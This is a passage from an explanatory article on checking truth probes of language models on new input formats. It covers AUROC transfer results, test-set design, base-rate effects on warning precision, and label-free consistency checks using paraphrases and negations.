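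It is less clear how to interpret interference like that in Xu and colleagues' experiments. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs should be as it takes in new information. Changing an answer after hearing several people disagree may be a reasonable update if the model has some reason to trust them.

### Checking a probe on new inputs

Anyone who wants to use a truth probe on a new kind of text should first test the frozen probe on labelled statements in that format. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained probes on plain text for use in chats, then tested them on held-out true and false statements in chat format. The AUROC was 0.92 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 for Qwen3 8B, compared with about 0.98 for probes used in their own format. The change of format did little harm, but the researchers warn that the probes may still follow likelihood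 or coherence when the *content* changes, as it does with claims that people believed in an earlier era.

The test set doesn't have to be huge, since an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.02 with 100 true and 100 false statements. It should include unlikely truths and plausible falsehoods, because otherwise a probe can pass by tracking how likely a statement is instead of whether it is true. The statements should also match the intended use in length, language and the amount of text around the claim.

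A good AUROC doesn't determine where to put the cut-off, which should be checked with a realistic share of false statements. Suppose a probe catches 90% of false statements and wrongly flags 10% of true ones, and 5% of the statements in actual use are false. Out of 1,000 statements, it would flag 45 false ones and 95 true ones, so only about a third of its warnings would be correct.

Some of a probe's errors can be detected without labels. A statement and a faithful paraphrase have the same truth value, so if the probe calls one true and the other false, exactly one verdict is wrong. If this happens in 20% of pairs, at least 10% of all verdicts are wrong. The real error rate could be much higher, because the probe can also be wrong about both versions. A statement and its negation allow the same check, except that their verdicts should differ.

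The last check is to ask the model about the fact in several plain wordings, without suggesting an answer. If the model answers correctly and consistently but the probe gives the misspelled statement a low score, that score is not evidence that the model lacks the fact. If the model also gets the plain questions wrong, it may not know the fact, and a different probe is unlikely to help.
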